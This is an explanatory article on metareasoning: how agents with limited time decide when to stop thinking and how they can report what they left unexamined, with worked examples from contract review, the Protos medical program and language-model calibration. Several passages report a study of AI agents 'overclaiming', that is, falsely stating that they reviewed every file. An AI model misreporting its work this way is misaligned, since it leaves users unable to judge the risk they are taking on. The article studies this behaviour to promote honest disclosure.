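# When agents should know and report the limits of their own deliberation

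## What it means for an agent to leave something unconsidered

An agent with limited time, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, stops thinking before it has considered everything that bears on its task. Since the 1950s, researchers in economics, statistics and artificial intelligence have asked how such an agent should choose what to think about and when to stop. They call this reasoning about reasoning *metareasoning*. A related question is whether the agent can tell how much it left out and whether it reports this truthfully. This question has become practical because people now hand long tasks to AI systems and often see only the final message.

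Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether 40 contracts are safe to sign. The agent reads 31 of them, finds nothing alarming, and answers that the contracts are safe.

The agent's most obvious omission here is the nine files it never opened. It had the list of 40 files and a record of which ones it had opened, so it could say exactly how many it had left unopened, though not what they contained.

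The agent also left something unconsidered in the files it did read, and this omission is less visible. File 4 gives one distributor the exclusive right to sell in Germany, and file 27 gives the same right to another. The agent knows that contracts can contradict each other, but each clause is harmless alone, and it never compared the two. It read 31 of the 40 files (78%), but those form only 465 of the 780 possible pairs, so it could have checked at most 60% of the pairs for conflicts. For conflicts that only show up across three documents, the share drops to about 45%. These figures are upper limits, because the agent can read two files without comparing them. It could calculate how many comparisons exist, but it has no ready list of the ones it failed to make.

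An agent can also miss risks it has no concept of. Say a country has just introduced a levy on companies that store customer records under a certain type of contract, and the agent has never come across the idea of such a levy. It reads the storage clause in file 12 and moves on. Because it has no concept of the levy, it cannot assign it any probability, even a low one. Philosophers and economists call this condition *unawareness*, and rereading all 40 files would not fix it.

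### Right, complete, or stable under further thought

People who receive the answer "safe to sign" may want to know whether it is true, whether the agent did the work, or whether the agent would answer differently if it kept deliberating. Small changes to the contract case show that these are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. In the table, "complete" means only that the agent read every file, as the company asked.

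| What happened | Is the answer right? | Was the work complete? | Would more thinking change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nine unread files are harmless | Yes | No | No |
| One unread file contains a ruinous penalty | No | No | Yes |
| The agent read all 40 but never compared the two exclusivity clauses | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent read all 40, and the only danger is the levy it has never heard of | No | Yes | No |
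| An unread file contains a frightening clause that has no legal force, which the agent would not realise | Yes | No | Yes, for the worse |

More deliberation can move an agent from a right answer to a wrong one, as in the last row. The levy row shows that an agent that thinks twice as long and reaches the same answer has learned very little about dangers it cannot conceive of.

There is experimental evidence that an agent can complete its work and still get the answer wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents five file-review tasks much like the contract case, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. They planted between one and four defects in each set of files and recorded everything the agents did. Reviews that had opened every file still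 missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Shallow reading explains some of these misses. The researchers counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had come into the agent's view, and 17.8% of the reviews that passed this test had read less than half of the lines. But even when every line needed to spot a defect had come into view, agents reported the defect only 83.2% of the time. When some or all of those lines were missing, they reported it 1.8% of the time.

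The questions also differ in who can answer them, and when. Anyone with a record of the agent's actions can check immediately whether it opened 40 files. Establishing whether the contracts were safe may require a good lawyer or several years. Whether more thinking would change the answer is a prediction about the agent itself, and the only direct test is to let it keep thinking, which uses the time that stopping was meant to save.

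### The vocabulary

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text, which lets it answer questions or write code. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. An *agent*, broadly, is anything that perceives and acts. An AI agent today is usually a language model running in a loop with tools. For example, it might open a file, read it, and choose what to do next.

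The *transcript* is the full record of an agent's messages, its tool calls and the results that came back. In the contract case, it contains the text of 31 files, and the agent's *coverage*, the share of the requested material that it examined, is 31 out of 40. A transcript is good evidence of what reached the agent and much weaker evidence of how the agent reasoned about it. Here it establishes that the other nine files never reached the agent, but it may not show whether the agent ever weighed file 4 against file 27.

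*Deliberation* is all the thinking, searching and checking that the agent does before it answers. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a meta-level machine that controls the computations of an object-level machine. At the *object level* the agent thinks about contracts, and at the *meta level* it considers whether to open file 32, go back and compare the exclusivity clauses, or stop its review. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes metareasoning as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. The *budget* is whatever limits the deliberation, such as minutes, money, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Some budgets are hard deadlines. Others always let the agent continue, but each further minute makes the answer worth a little less.

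*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is correct on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration concerns whether answers are right and has little to do with whether the work was complete. Suppose an agent reviews many batches of contracts, reads about three quarters of each, and always says it is 90% sure that the batch is safe. If nine in ten of these batches turn out to be safe, the agent is perfectly calibrated on them, even though it finished none of the reviews.

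### Where the idea comes from

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. The standard economic model of the time assumed an agent with complete information and the ability to work out its best option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace it with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. One of his examples was chess, where an exact solution would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He saw no reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. He proposed *satisficing*, in which an agent sets a threshold for what is good enough, goes through the options one by one, and takes the first that meets it.

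The statistician I. J. Good kept the goal of maximising and changed what the agent should maximise. In Good's *Rational Decisions*, a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 that appeared in print the following year, he pointed out that the rules of rational behaviour themselves cost time and effort to apply. He went on to distinguish Type I rationality, which follows decision theory whatever the cost of the thinking, from Type II, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (Sources disagree on the date of this distinction. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit the 1952 paper, while Russell and Subramanian cite an essay of 1971.)

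In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so the classical theory requires them to compute it before betting, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether one could amend the theory to allow for such costs. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but admitted that he could not prove it.

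In the late 1980s computer scientists turned the idea into something a program could use. Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), argued that under time pressure a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, because the delay may do more harm than the extra accuracy does good. He divided the value of a computation into the benefit of the better decision it leads to and the drawbacks of the computing itself, mainly delay. He also criticized satisficing, because he thought simple "good enough" rules can fall far short of what a more careful analysis would achieve, and that in medicine this would harm patients.

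Horvitz and colleagues worked through such a case in 1989. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody acts, she risks cardiac arrest. If they are not and doctors put her on a ventilator anyway, she faces a long hospital stay and perhaps pneumonia. A program can estimate the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical knowledge, but the estimate sharpens only gradually, and the patient may be getting worse in the meantime. The researchers therefore had the program estimate, before it finished, what probability it would arrive at if it had time to finish. This turns the question of whether more thinking would change the answer into something a machine can calculate. Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), describes Protos, a program that used such estimates to decide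 when to stop computing and recommend a treatment. He found that spending some of the limited computing time on metareasoning can be worthwhile, even though it leaves less time for the patient's problem.

Over the same years, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general approach in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1989). They tested it on games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), their Othello program soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function, so the advantage must have come from how the program chose which positions to examine and which to ignore. However, it relied on a simplifying assumption that Russell and Wefald showed to be untenable in general.

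Horvitz pointed out in 1987 that this theory has a limit. The axioms of probability and utility tell an agent how to update its beliefs and choose among actions once somebody has laid out the possibilities, but not which possibilities to lay out. An agent can use the theory to ask whether file 32 is worth opening and, with more difficulty, whether a round of cross-checking is worth the time, but it cannot use the theory in the same way to ask about the levy.

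### Why an omission is not in itself a fault

Russell and Subramanian state that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that searched for the provably right move would take perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find it. An agent can't solve this by working out the ideal set of things to skip, because that meta-level problem is often harder than the original one and uses the same limited time. So a rational agent leaves things out, and some of its choices about what to leave out will be bad.

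Their remedy is to judge the agent's program rather than the single decision. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine, in the environment it has to work in. By this standard, whether the agent was wrong to stop at 31 depends on how the habit of stopping there works out over many reviews, not on the fact that one unread file contained a ruinous penalty. But if opening a file costs a few cents and a bad contract costs a million euros, stopping at 31 is poor judgment by any standard, especially when the company asked about 40.

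Whether it makes sense to stop before reading every file depends on how serious a mistake would be and how urgent the signature is, and the company usually knows both better than the agent does. If the agent reports that it read 31 of the 40 files and found no problem in them, the company can pay to have the other nine read, read them itself, or accept the risk. If the agent falsely reports that it reviewed all 40, the company can't make that choice because it doesn't know nine files are unread.

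Smyth and colleagues call this second kind of report *overclaiming*, meaning that the agent claims to have done work that its own transcript shows it did not do. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on whether all 40 contracts turn out to be fine. It also separates honesty from the quality of the review. In their experiment, agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the planted defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete one missed 58.2%. (Admissions were more common in the proof-checking task, where the defects were especially hard to find.) Even so, users who received an admission knew not to assume that the work had no other defects.

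How much an agent should disclose depends on what it was in a position to know. No agent can list everything it failed to consider, and such a list would be too long to be useful. The contract agent has nothing specific to report about the levy. It could say that it read the documents one at a time and did not check them against each other for conflicts. The nine unopened files are the easiest to disclose, because the agent knows how many there are and can report the number in one sentence.

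## Calculating whether more thinking is worth its cost

When the contract agent stopped at 31 files, opening file 32 could help the company only if something in it might change the agent's advice. If one contract in a thousand contains a hidden €1 million penalty, and the agent would be sure to spot it, opening the file saves the company €1,000 on average, far more than the few cents it costs. The theory of metareasoning applies this calculation to any decision and any piece of thinking.

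### The value of one more step

Suppose an agent has an estimate, U(a), of the value of each action a it could take. If it acts now, it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

If it thinks for one more step, its estimates may change from U(a) to some new values U′(a), and it will take whichever action looks best then. It can't know the new values in advance, but it may know which revisions are possible and how likely each one is. So it can go through the possible revisions, note for each what its preferred action would then be worth, and average these figures by probability (written E below). The value of the computation is this average, minus what the agent would get by acting now, minus the cost of the step:

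value of computation = E[max U′(a)] − max U(a) − cost

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, recalculates the values, and repeats this until no available computation has a value above zero. Then it acts. Horvitz and colleagues count delay and memory among the costs, and measure both costs and benefits in utility so that the agent can subtract the costs from the benefits. A computation can be almost anything that informs the choice, including asking the client a question, which takes some of the client's time.

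Suppose an agent knows that option A is worth 10 and estimates that option B is worth 8. One more step of thinking will revise the estimate of B to either 13 or 3, with equal chance. The average of 13 and 3 is still 8, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should raise it immediately. Thinking helps because the agent chooses after it sees the result. If the estimate rises to 13, the agent takes B, and if it falls to 3, the agent takes A and gets 10. The average is 11.5, which is 1.5 more than it would get by taking A now.

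The agent should think if the step costs 1, but stop and take A if it costs 2, since thinking would then lose 0.5 on average.

An agent that stops when the next step would cost 2 is right to stop, but it still has a good deal to disclose. It knows that the step it skipped had a 50% chance of reversing its choice, and someone who hears only "A is better" will probably assume the choice was much firmer. A company with an idle analyst might also be able to do the same step for 0.5, in which case it should.

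A step can also be certain to change an estimate and still have no value to the decision. If the step would move B's estimate by 1.9, to either 9.9 or 6.1, the agent would still choose A.

All of these calculations depend on the agent's forecast of its own thinking. If it wrongly believes the step can move B by at most 1, it will calculate a gain of zero and stop, even if the step would actually have moved B by more.

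### When no single step can change the choice

The formula above values one step at a time, which can give badly wrong results. Suppose again that A is worth 10 and the estimate of B starts at 8, but the agent can now take two steps of thinking, each equally likely to raise or lower that estimate by 1.5. After one step, the estimate is 9.5 or 6.5. A is still better in both cases, so a single step gains nothing, and an agent that looks only one step ahead stops at once, however little time the step would take.

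After both steps, the estimate for B is 11 with probability one quarter, 8 with probability one half, and 5 with probability one quarter. The agent switches to B only at 11, where it gains 1, so the two steps have an expected value of 0.25. Subtracting 0.05 for each step leaves 0.15. The agent can do slightly better by stopping if the first step lowers the estimate to 6.5, because a second step could raise it only to 8, which is too low to switch. It then takes the second step only half the time, so the average deduction falls to 0.075 and the net value rises to 0.175.

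The two exclusivity clauses in files 4 and 27 work the same way. An agent that asks whether each file alone could change its advice will undervalue both files.

Russell and Wefald, whose Othello program relied on this shortcut, called it the single-step assumption. It often works because the agent recalculates after every step, so it can continue later if things begin to look promising. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the shortcut also gives the best possible policy when each further computation helps less than the one before. It fails when thinking helps only after several steps.

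Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues. An agent that uses the rule may therefore stop too early, but it never thinks too long. They also proved that stopping is best if the rule would recommend stopping in every state the agent could still reach. The two-step example does not meet this condition, because at 9.5 the rule would recommend going on. An agent could tell its user whether it had found only that the next step was not worth taking, or that no sequence of steps it could foresee was worth taking, which is a much stronger claim.

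### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

To avoid the one-step error, the agent has to plan its thinking as it would plan a series of moves in the world. The standard tool for such planning is the Markov decision process, a model that specifies states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In a *meta-level decision process*, the states are the agent's possible beliefs, and the actions are its possible computations plus the option to stop. Each computation changes the beliefs with known probabilities and has a negative reward. The reward for stopping is the value the agent then expects from the best action it could take in the world.

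One solves a small process of this kind by starting at the end and working back. For the two-step example, the calculation has three lines:

| Estimate of B | Steps left | Worth of stopping | Worth of thinking once more, then choosing well | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.5 | 1 | 10 | ½ × 11 + ½ × 10 − 0.05 = 10.45 | Think |
| 6.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 − 0.05 = 9.95 | Stop |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | ½ × 10.45 + ½ × 10 − 0.05 = 10.175 | Think |

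The last line gives the same 0.175 as before. In this fuller sense, the value of a computation is the improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the expected cost of the whole sequence.

Hay and colleagues showed that, for such processes, the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect knowledge divided by the cost of a step. If perfect knowledge would improve a decision by 3 and each step costs 0.05, the agent should expect to take no more than 60 steps. This limits only the average. In one example, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Each simulated trial of the uncertain option counts for or against it. Whenever successes and failures balance, the agent is back where it started, and it should run another trial if the cost per trial is low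 enough. It will stop eventually, but no fixed number of trials is sure to be enough, and their total cost can exceed what the decision was worth. The cost of past trials doesn't affect whether the next one is worth running.

Another of their examples matters for an agent that wants to list its omissions in order of importance. The agent chooses among a gamble worth 1.5 or −1.5, a safer option worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third option of known value. It can use resources to find out what the gamble or the safer option is worth. If the known option is worth 0, looking into the gamble gains 0.25 before subtracting those resources, and looking into the safer option gains nothing, because the agent would choose it either way. If the known option is worth 1, looking into the safer option gains 0.375, while the gain for the gamble stays at 0.25. The order reverses even though the gamble and the safer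 option are unchanged. The importance of an unexamined item therefore depends on the other options, so the agent can't simply look it up and report it.

### Protos, a program that decided when to stop

Horvitz built these ideas into Protos, the medical program from the late 1980s. In the case of the patient with breathing trouble, the choice is to ventilate or wait, and her lungs are either failing or not, which makes four possible outcomes. In one of his models, waiting when nothing is seriously wrong has a utility of 1.00, needless ventilation 0.65, prompt treatment of failing lungs 0.25, and leaving them untreated 0.02. Ventilation gains 0.23 if her lungs are failing and loses 0.35 if they are not, so it is the better choice once the probability that they are failing passes about 60%. The program therefore only has to work out whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

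The probability needed to justify ventilation also rises as the program computes, because delay makes treatment less beneficial, lowering the 0.25 towards 0.02.

To estimate the probability, Protos split its medical network into many subproblems and solved the most informative ones first. It always had a lower and an upper bound on the answer it would reach if it finished, and the unsolved subproblems accounted for the gap. Horvitz and colleagues tried the method on an intensive-care network of 37 variables. One way of splitting it gave 144 subproblems, and in a typical run the gap halved about every 36 seconds on the hardware of the time.

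Before each subproblem, the program calculated whether solving it was worth the delay. It treated the final probability as equally likely to lie anywhere between the current bounds. It had a rough estimate of how much the bounds would narrow, so it went through the places where the narrower interval might fall and checked whether a different treatment would then look better. It averaged the gain across these possibilities and subtracted the harm from waiting. It stopped when the result was no longer positive.

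Protos could stop for two different reasons. In one of Horvitz's runs, the upper bound on the probability fell below the threshold after Protos had solved 6 of 108 subproblems. Solving the other 102 could still have changed the probability but not the decision. A program can then report that it hasn't finished and that finishing wouldn't change the decision, provided its network and utilities are right. In other runs, Protos stopped because the expected benefit of more computing no longer justified the delay. The threshold still lay between the bounds, so more computing might have reversed the recommendation. Protos could show the bounds and the threshold on one graph when it stopped, so a doctor could see how open the question still was.

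Horvitz considered a simpler policy of stopping only when a bound crosses the threshold. The program then does not have to calculate the value of each step, but it will keep a patient waiting for a proof that is no longer worth the delay.

The stopping point depended heavily on the utilities. With one set of observations, Protos stopped after 112 seconds. Horvitz then narrowed the difference in utility between treating failing lungs and missing them, and made the benefit of treatment fade more slowly. With the same observations, Protos ran for 232 seconds and recommended the opposite. A doctor who might disagree with the utilities would need to see them, because they determined both the recommendation and how long Protos deliberated before making it.

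Protos could also finish the calculation after it had stopped and show the final answer. In one example, the final probability was very close to the midpoint of the bounds it had reached when it stopped. An agent with idle time could routinely check its forecasts this way.

These runs show how the program behaves in individual cases with sample utilities, which is weaker evidence than a trial on patients would be. Protos handled only two actions and two conditions at a time. It also looked only a short way ahead, and Horvitz wanted a version that would not halt when "great inferential value lies just around the corner".

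### Learning a stopping policy by trial and error

Solving the whole meta-level process takes far too long for all but small problems. Callaway and colleagues' method, *Bayesian metalevel policy search*, avoids this by placing the value of a computation between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the gain if the agent performs the computation and then acts immediately. The upper one is the gain from perfect information about the whole problem. This upper limit is often very loose, so the method also uses the gain from perfect information about only the part of the problem that the computation concerns. It scores each computation by a weighted mix of the three gains, minus a weighted cost, and stops when no score is above zero.

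The two-step example shows how this can lead the agent to follow the best policy. At the start, the one-step gain is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. If the cost has a weight of 1, any mix that gives perfect information a weight above 0.2 exceeds the cost of 0.05, so the agent starts thinking. After a bad first step, perfect information is worth 0 and the agent stops, but after a good one, both gains are 0.5 and it continues.

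The program learns the weights by practice. It tries a set of weights on thousands of simulated problems, records the average reward minus a penalty for thinking, and uses a statistical search (Bayesian optimisation) to pick the next set. It needs few rounds because it has only three free numbers to learn. Researchers have since used a reward of the same form, benefit minus a penalty for thinking, to train language models.

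In the simplest test, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes and could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence first. Callaway and colleagues could calculate the true value of every computation in this test. Combinations of the quantities that are easier to calculate accounted for 90.8% to 100% of the variation in that value, depending on the cost of thinking. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy and, on average, 20.3% above the one-step rule.

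They then tested it on choices among two to five options and on planning a route through a branching tree of hidden rewards. The "blinkered" policy in the table comes from Hay and colleagues, though Callaway and colleagues had to adapt it for planning. It looks many steps ahead, but only at computations about one option at a time. The scores are rewards minus the cost of thinking, given per step of the route in the planning column.

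| Policy | Choosing among options | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for large trees |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The bottom row shows why a careful agent shouldn't always think more. In the planning task, an agent that uncovered every reward before it moved paid far more for the information than it could earn from the route.

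In their last test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and one supercomputer to simulate the damage. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado devastates carries a penalty of 20, so evacuation is the better choice whenever the risk is above 5%. Each city starts at a risk of 10%. One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the risk to exactly 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good, so a single simulation gains nothing. A second clear simulation lowers it to 3.3%, which makes staying the better choice. A manager who valued simulations one at a time would therefore have no reason to run the first.

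The learned policy took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation. To be safe, Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, which meant at most one fewer simulation over the whole day. The policy made better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities did, whether there were 10 cities or 30, and with simulations that took from 15 minutes to 16 hours. A follow-up, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), uses the same kind of mix to discover planning strategies.

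The method has two drawbacks that matter outside such tests. Calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The program also needs an accurate model of its own thinking, including every computation it could perform and the likely results. The tornado manager has such a model, but an agent with 40 contracts has at best a rough one.

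### Deciding how long to think takes thought

An agent that calculates the value of its next step spends time on that calculation, and deciding whether the calculation is worth making takes time too. Horvitz describes metareasoning as using up time that the agent could spend on the real problem. The last calculation also takes time, and it shows only that the agent should already have stopped.

Once a theory of rational choice takes the chooser's limits into account, each decision raises a higher-order decision about how to make it, and so on without end. David Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) treats this regress as one of the best-known paradoxes in the field and reviews two kinds of reply. One lowers the standard that a rational agent has to meet, and the other judges behaviour indirectly, by the rationality of the process behind it.

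In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that can either think or act at every moment while the world keeps changing, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than solving the original planning problem, so the extra work doesn't grow exponentially.

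The theorem is of little help to an agent short of time, because it compares metareasoning with running the planner until it finishes, and the agent is metareasoning precisely because it doesn't have time for that. Lin and colleagues give three reasons why the perfect schedule is impractical. Finding it takes appreciably longer than solving the problem itself, so the agent must divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress. Setting up the metareasoning problem may require the agent to run the planner to the end, and by then it already has its answer. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance what each step of the planner will do.

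Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that three other settings that most real metareasoning systems would have to deal with are also hard in the stricter sense.

Lin and colleagues settled for a rough estimate. Their program measured how much its last round of thinking had improved its bounds, assumed the next round would improve them by no more than that, and continued if the likely gain exceeded the cost. They tested it on a 100 by 100 grid with strong winds. In one version, the agent's initial rule of thumb had an average cost of 1,089 to reach the goal, against 104 for a perfect plan. With that much room for improvement, the program beat every fixed schedule of thinking they tried, without any tuning. In another version, the wind blew the agent away from the goal while it thought. The best approach there was to think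 for one to three rounds and then move, but the program sometimes thought for too long and got stuck.

They also tried the obvious fix for the one-step error, looking several rounds ahead, but this made performance worse because each prediction relied on the one before it and the errors accumulated. So an agent may know that one-step estimates make it stop too early and still have no reliable way to work out by how much.

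### Ways to end the regress, and what an agent can then report

Horvitz answers that the regress seems threatening only if deciding how to think is as difficult as thinking, and often it is easier. One level of calculation about how to think can bring most of the benefit while using little computation. Every program already has some policy about when to stop, even if the policy is just to run until it finishes. Several methods keep the added computation small, and they differ in what they allow an agent to say about the work it left undone.

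One way to calculate whether more thinking is worthwhile is to use methods whose progress is predictable. An *anytime algorithm* returns its best answer so far whenever the agent interrupts it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, say such an algorithm should produce something of value in any amount of time, never let its results get worse, improve without sudden jumps, and eventually reach the full answer. Engineers can run the algorithm beforehand on many problems of the same kind to measure its *performance profile*, a curve of expected answer quality against time.

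When the agent has a profile, a one-line formula can give the stopping time. Suppose the quality after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, where 1 is a complete answer and k is the speed of progress, and each second of delay subtracts c from the answer's value. The agent should stop when quality is rising by only c per second, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, Horvitz and Breese get 9.16 seconds and a net value of 0.23. If c doubles, the agent should stop after 2.23 seconds, with a net value of 0.02. They allow a hundredth of a second for working out the formula, a fixed amount so small that the agent gains nothing by considering whether to spend it.

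The agent can use the same formula to calculate how much of the full answer's value it is missing when it stops. At the best stopping time, the missing share is c/k, which is 40% in the calmer case and 80% in the urgent one. An agent in a hurry can therefore be right to stop with a fifth of the value of a complete answer, and it could report this along with the fact that seven more seconds would have raised the share to 60%. These figures describe the average problem of its kind. Work on a particular problem may be stuck or nearly finished, and the bounds in Protos are then more informative because they apply to that specific problem.

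Horvitz and Breese also ask how long an agent should spend looking for a better method before it starts computing. Suppose it wants 90% of the full value, which takes 23 seconds at k = 0.1. If each second of preparation raises k by 0.02, their condition for the ideal split gives 5.7 seconds of preparation and 10.7 seconds of computing, 16.5 in all. If each second raises k by only 0.004, preparation takes more time than it saves, and the agent should start computing at once. The regress ends here, as before, because a simple formula gives the split.

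Another approach is to learn the policy in advance, as Callaway and colleagues did. Most of the metareasoning then happens during training and serves many later decisions. Somebody still has to decide how long to train, but can do so without the time pressure of an emergency. An agent with a learned policy has a score for every computation it did not perform, so it can report which ones it would have done next. It can also say why it stopped. If it stopped by choice, no remaining step seemed worth the computing time. If the budget ran out, as it does for the tornado manager after 24 hours, steps with positive scores may remain, and a user with more time would want to hear about them. The scores may not be accurate forecasts in a particular case, because training selects weights that lead to good decisions on average. They came close to the true values in the small prediction task, but nobody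 can check them in large planning problems, where the true values take too long to compute.

Bounded optimality also ends the regress. It is a standard for the program's performance over many decisions, so the agent no longer has to justify how long it thinks about each one. Russell and Subramanian applied this idea to an automated mail-sorting facility. They also constructed programs that keep a weaker, asymptotic form of optimality under any form of time pressure.

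Of these approaches, bounded optimality guarantees the least about what an agent can report. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. The best program for a task might follow a fixed rule such as "stop after 31 files" and never estimate what it is missing. Such a program can't explain why it stopped in this case or how likely further review was to change its conclusion. Its designers can instead supply a track record, such as how often reviews that stopped at that point had missed a serious defect. That figure could be useful to a company about to sign 40 contracts, provided that its contracts resemble those in the record.

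## Calibration and how far more thinking would move an answer

An agent can be well calibrated without ever finishing its work. Its calibration doesn't indicate how much its answers would change if it thought longer.

Two agents each report 70% confidence. The urn agent forecasts that tomorrow's draw from an urn of 70 red and 30 black balls will be red. It already knows everything relevant to the draw, so another year of thinking would leave its forecast at 70%. The clause agent is working out whether two contract clauses are compatible. The documents it has are enough to settle the question, but it has stopped partway through its analysis. One more step would raise its confidence to 95% with probability 2/3, or lower it to 20% with probability 1/3.

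Suppose each agent handles 3,000 cases. The ball is red in about 2,100 cases and the clauses are compatible in about 2,100, so both agents are perfectly calibrated. If the clause agent had taken the extra step every time, it would have raised its estimate to 95% in 2,000 cases, of which 1,900 were compatible, and lowered it to 20% in the other 1,000, of which 200 were compatible. It would still be perfectly calibrated, so someone who checks only calibration can't tell whether it took the step.

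### What the clause agent can report

The clause agent's average confidence after the step is 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 20% = 70%, the same as its confidence now. An agent that expects its estimate to rise on average should raise it immediately, a rule that also applied to the earlier estimate of option B.

Under this rule, the agent can still predict that its confidence will probably rise, since a rise is twice as likely as a fall. But the fall would be twice as large, 50 points against 25, so the expected change is zero.

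The rule does not restrict the size of the move. One more step would shift the clause agent's confidence by 33 points on average, up or down. The agent can therefore report that it is at 70%, and that one more step would probably raise this to 95% but has a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 20%. The urn agent can report that it is at 70% and that no amount of thinking would change this.

The size of the expected move also determines how much more accurate the agent would become. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a claim a 70% probability scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, so it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, a calibrated agent with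 probability p expects a score of p(1 − p).

After the step, the clause agent's expected squared error would be 0.0475 if it had moved to 95% and 0.16 if it had moved to 20%. The average is 0.085, which is 0.125 lower than before the step. The variance of the revision, meaning its average squared size, is 2/3 × 0.25² + 1/3 × 0.5², also 0.125.

These two figures always match. Write p for the probability now and q for the probability after more thinking:

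expected score after thinking = E[q − q²] = p − (p² + variance of q) = p(1 − p) − variance of q

The middle step uses the rule that q averages to p. An agent that can forecast how far its confidence would move can therefore forecast how much its Brier score would improve, without knowing which way the answer will go. The improvement can't exceed the current expected score of 0.21, which is what the agent would gain if more thinking settled the question completely. The clause agent's next step would remove about 60% of its expected error, and the urn agent's would remove none.

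### Predictable drift in language models

One can test such forecasts by letting an agent keep thinking in a random sample of cases and recording how its confidence changes. The changes should average about zero at every starting level of confidence.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) ran a test of this kind on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the tested model held its view at each stage. The researchers then checked whether the starting view predicted the change, and their score is the slope of that relationship. At a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 90% moves upwards by 8 percentage points more than one that starts at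 10%.

The slope should be zero, but when the models reasoned step by step, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. Models that leaned towards a claim tended to lean further as they reasoned. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely helped. Random mistakes in reading the starting view can't explain the result, because they would push the slope below zero. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, He and colleagues found no statistically significant drift.

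An agent that knows it drifts in this way should move towards its later view at once if that view is usually more accurate, but discount the later confidence if it is only talking itself into its first opinion. On the forecasting questions, the evidence favours discounting, since setups with more drift also had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step forecasts, with a slope of about 0.04, were less accurate than answering 50% to every question. Newer models may drift more or less than these did, so an agent's forecast of its own revisions deserves some caution until somebody has measured that agent's drift.

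### Older ideas about how firm a probability is

The economist John Maynard Keynes devoted a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) to what he called the weight of arguments, which a probability alone does not capture. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, he wrote, but it always increases the weight, because the conclusion then rests on a more substantial basis. In his *General Theory*, he warned against relying on matters that are "very uncertain". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) explains that he added a footnote to say he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to the earlier chapter.

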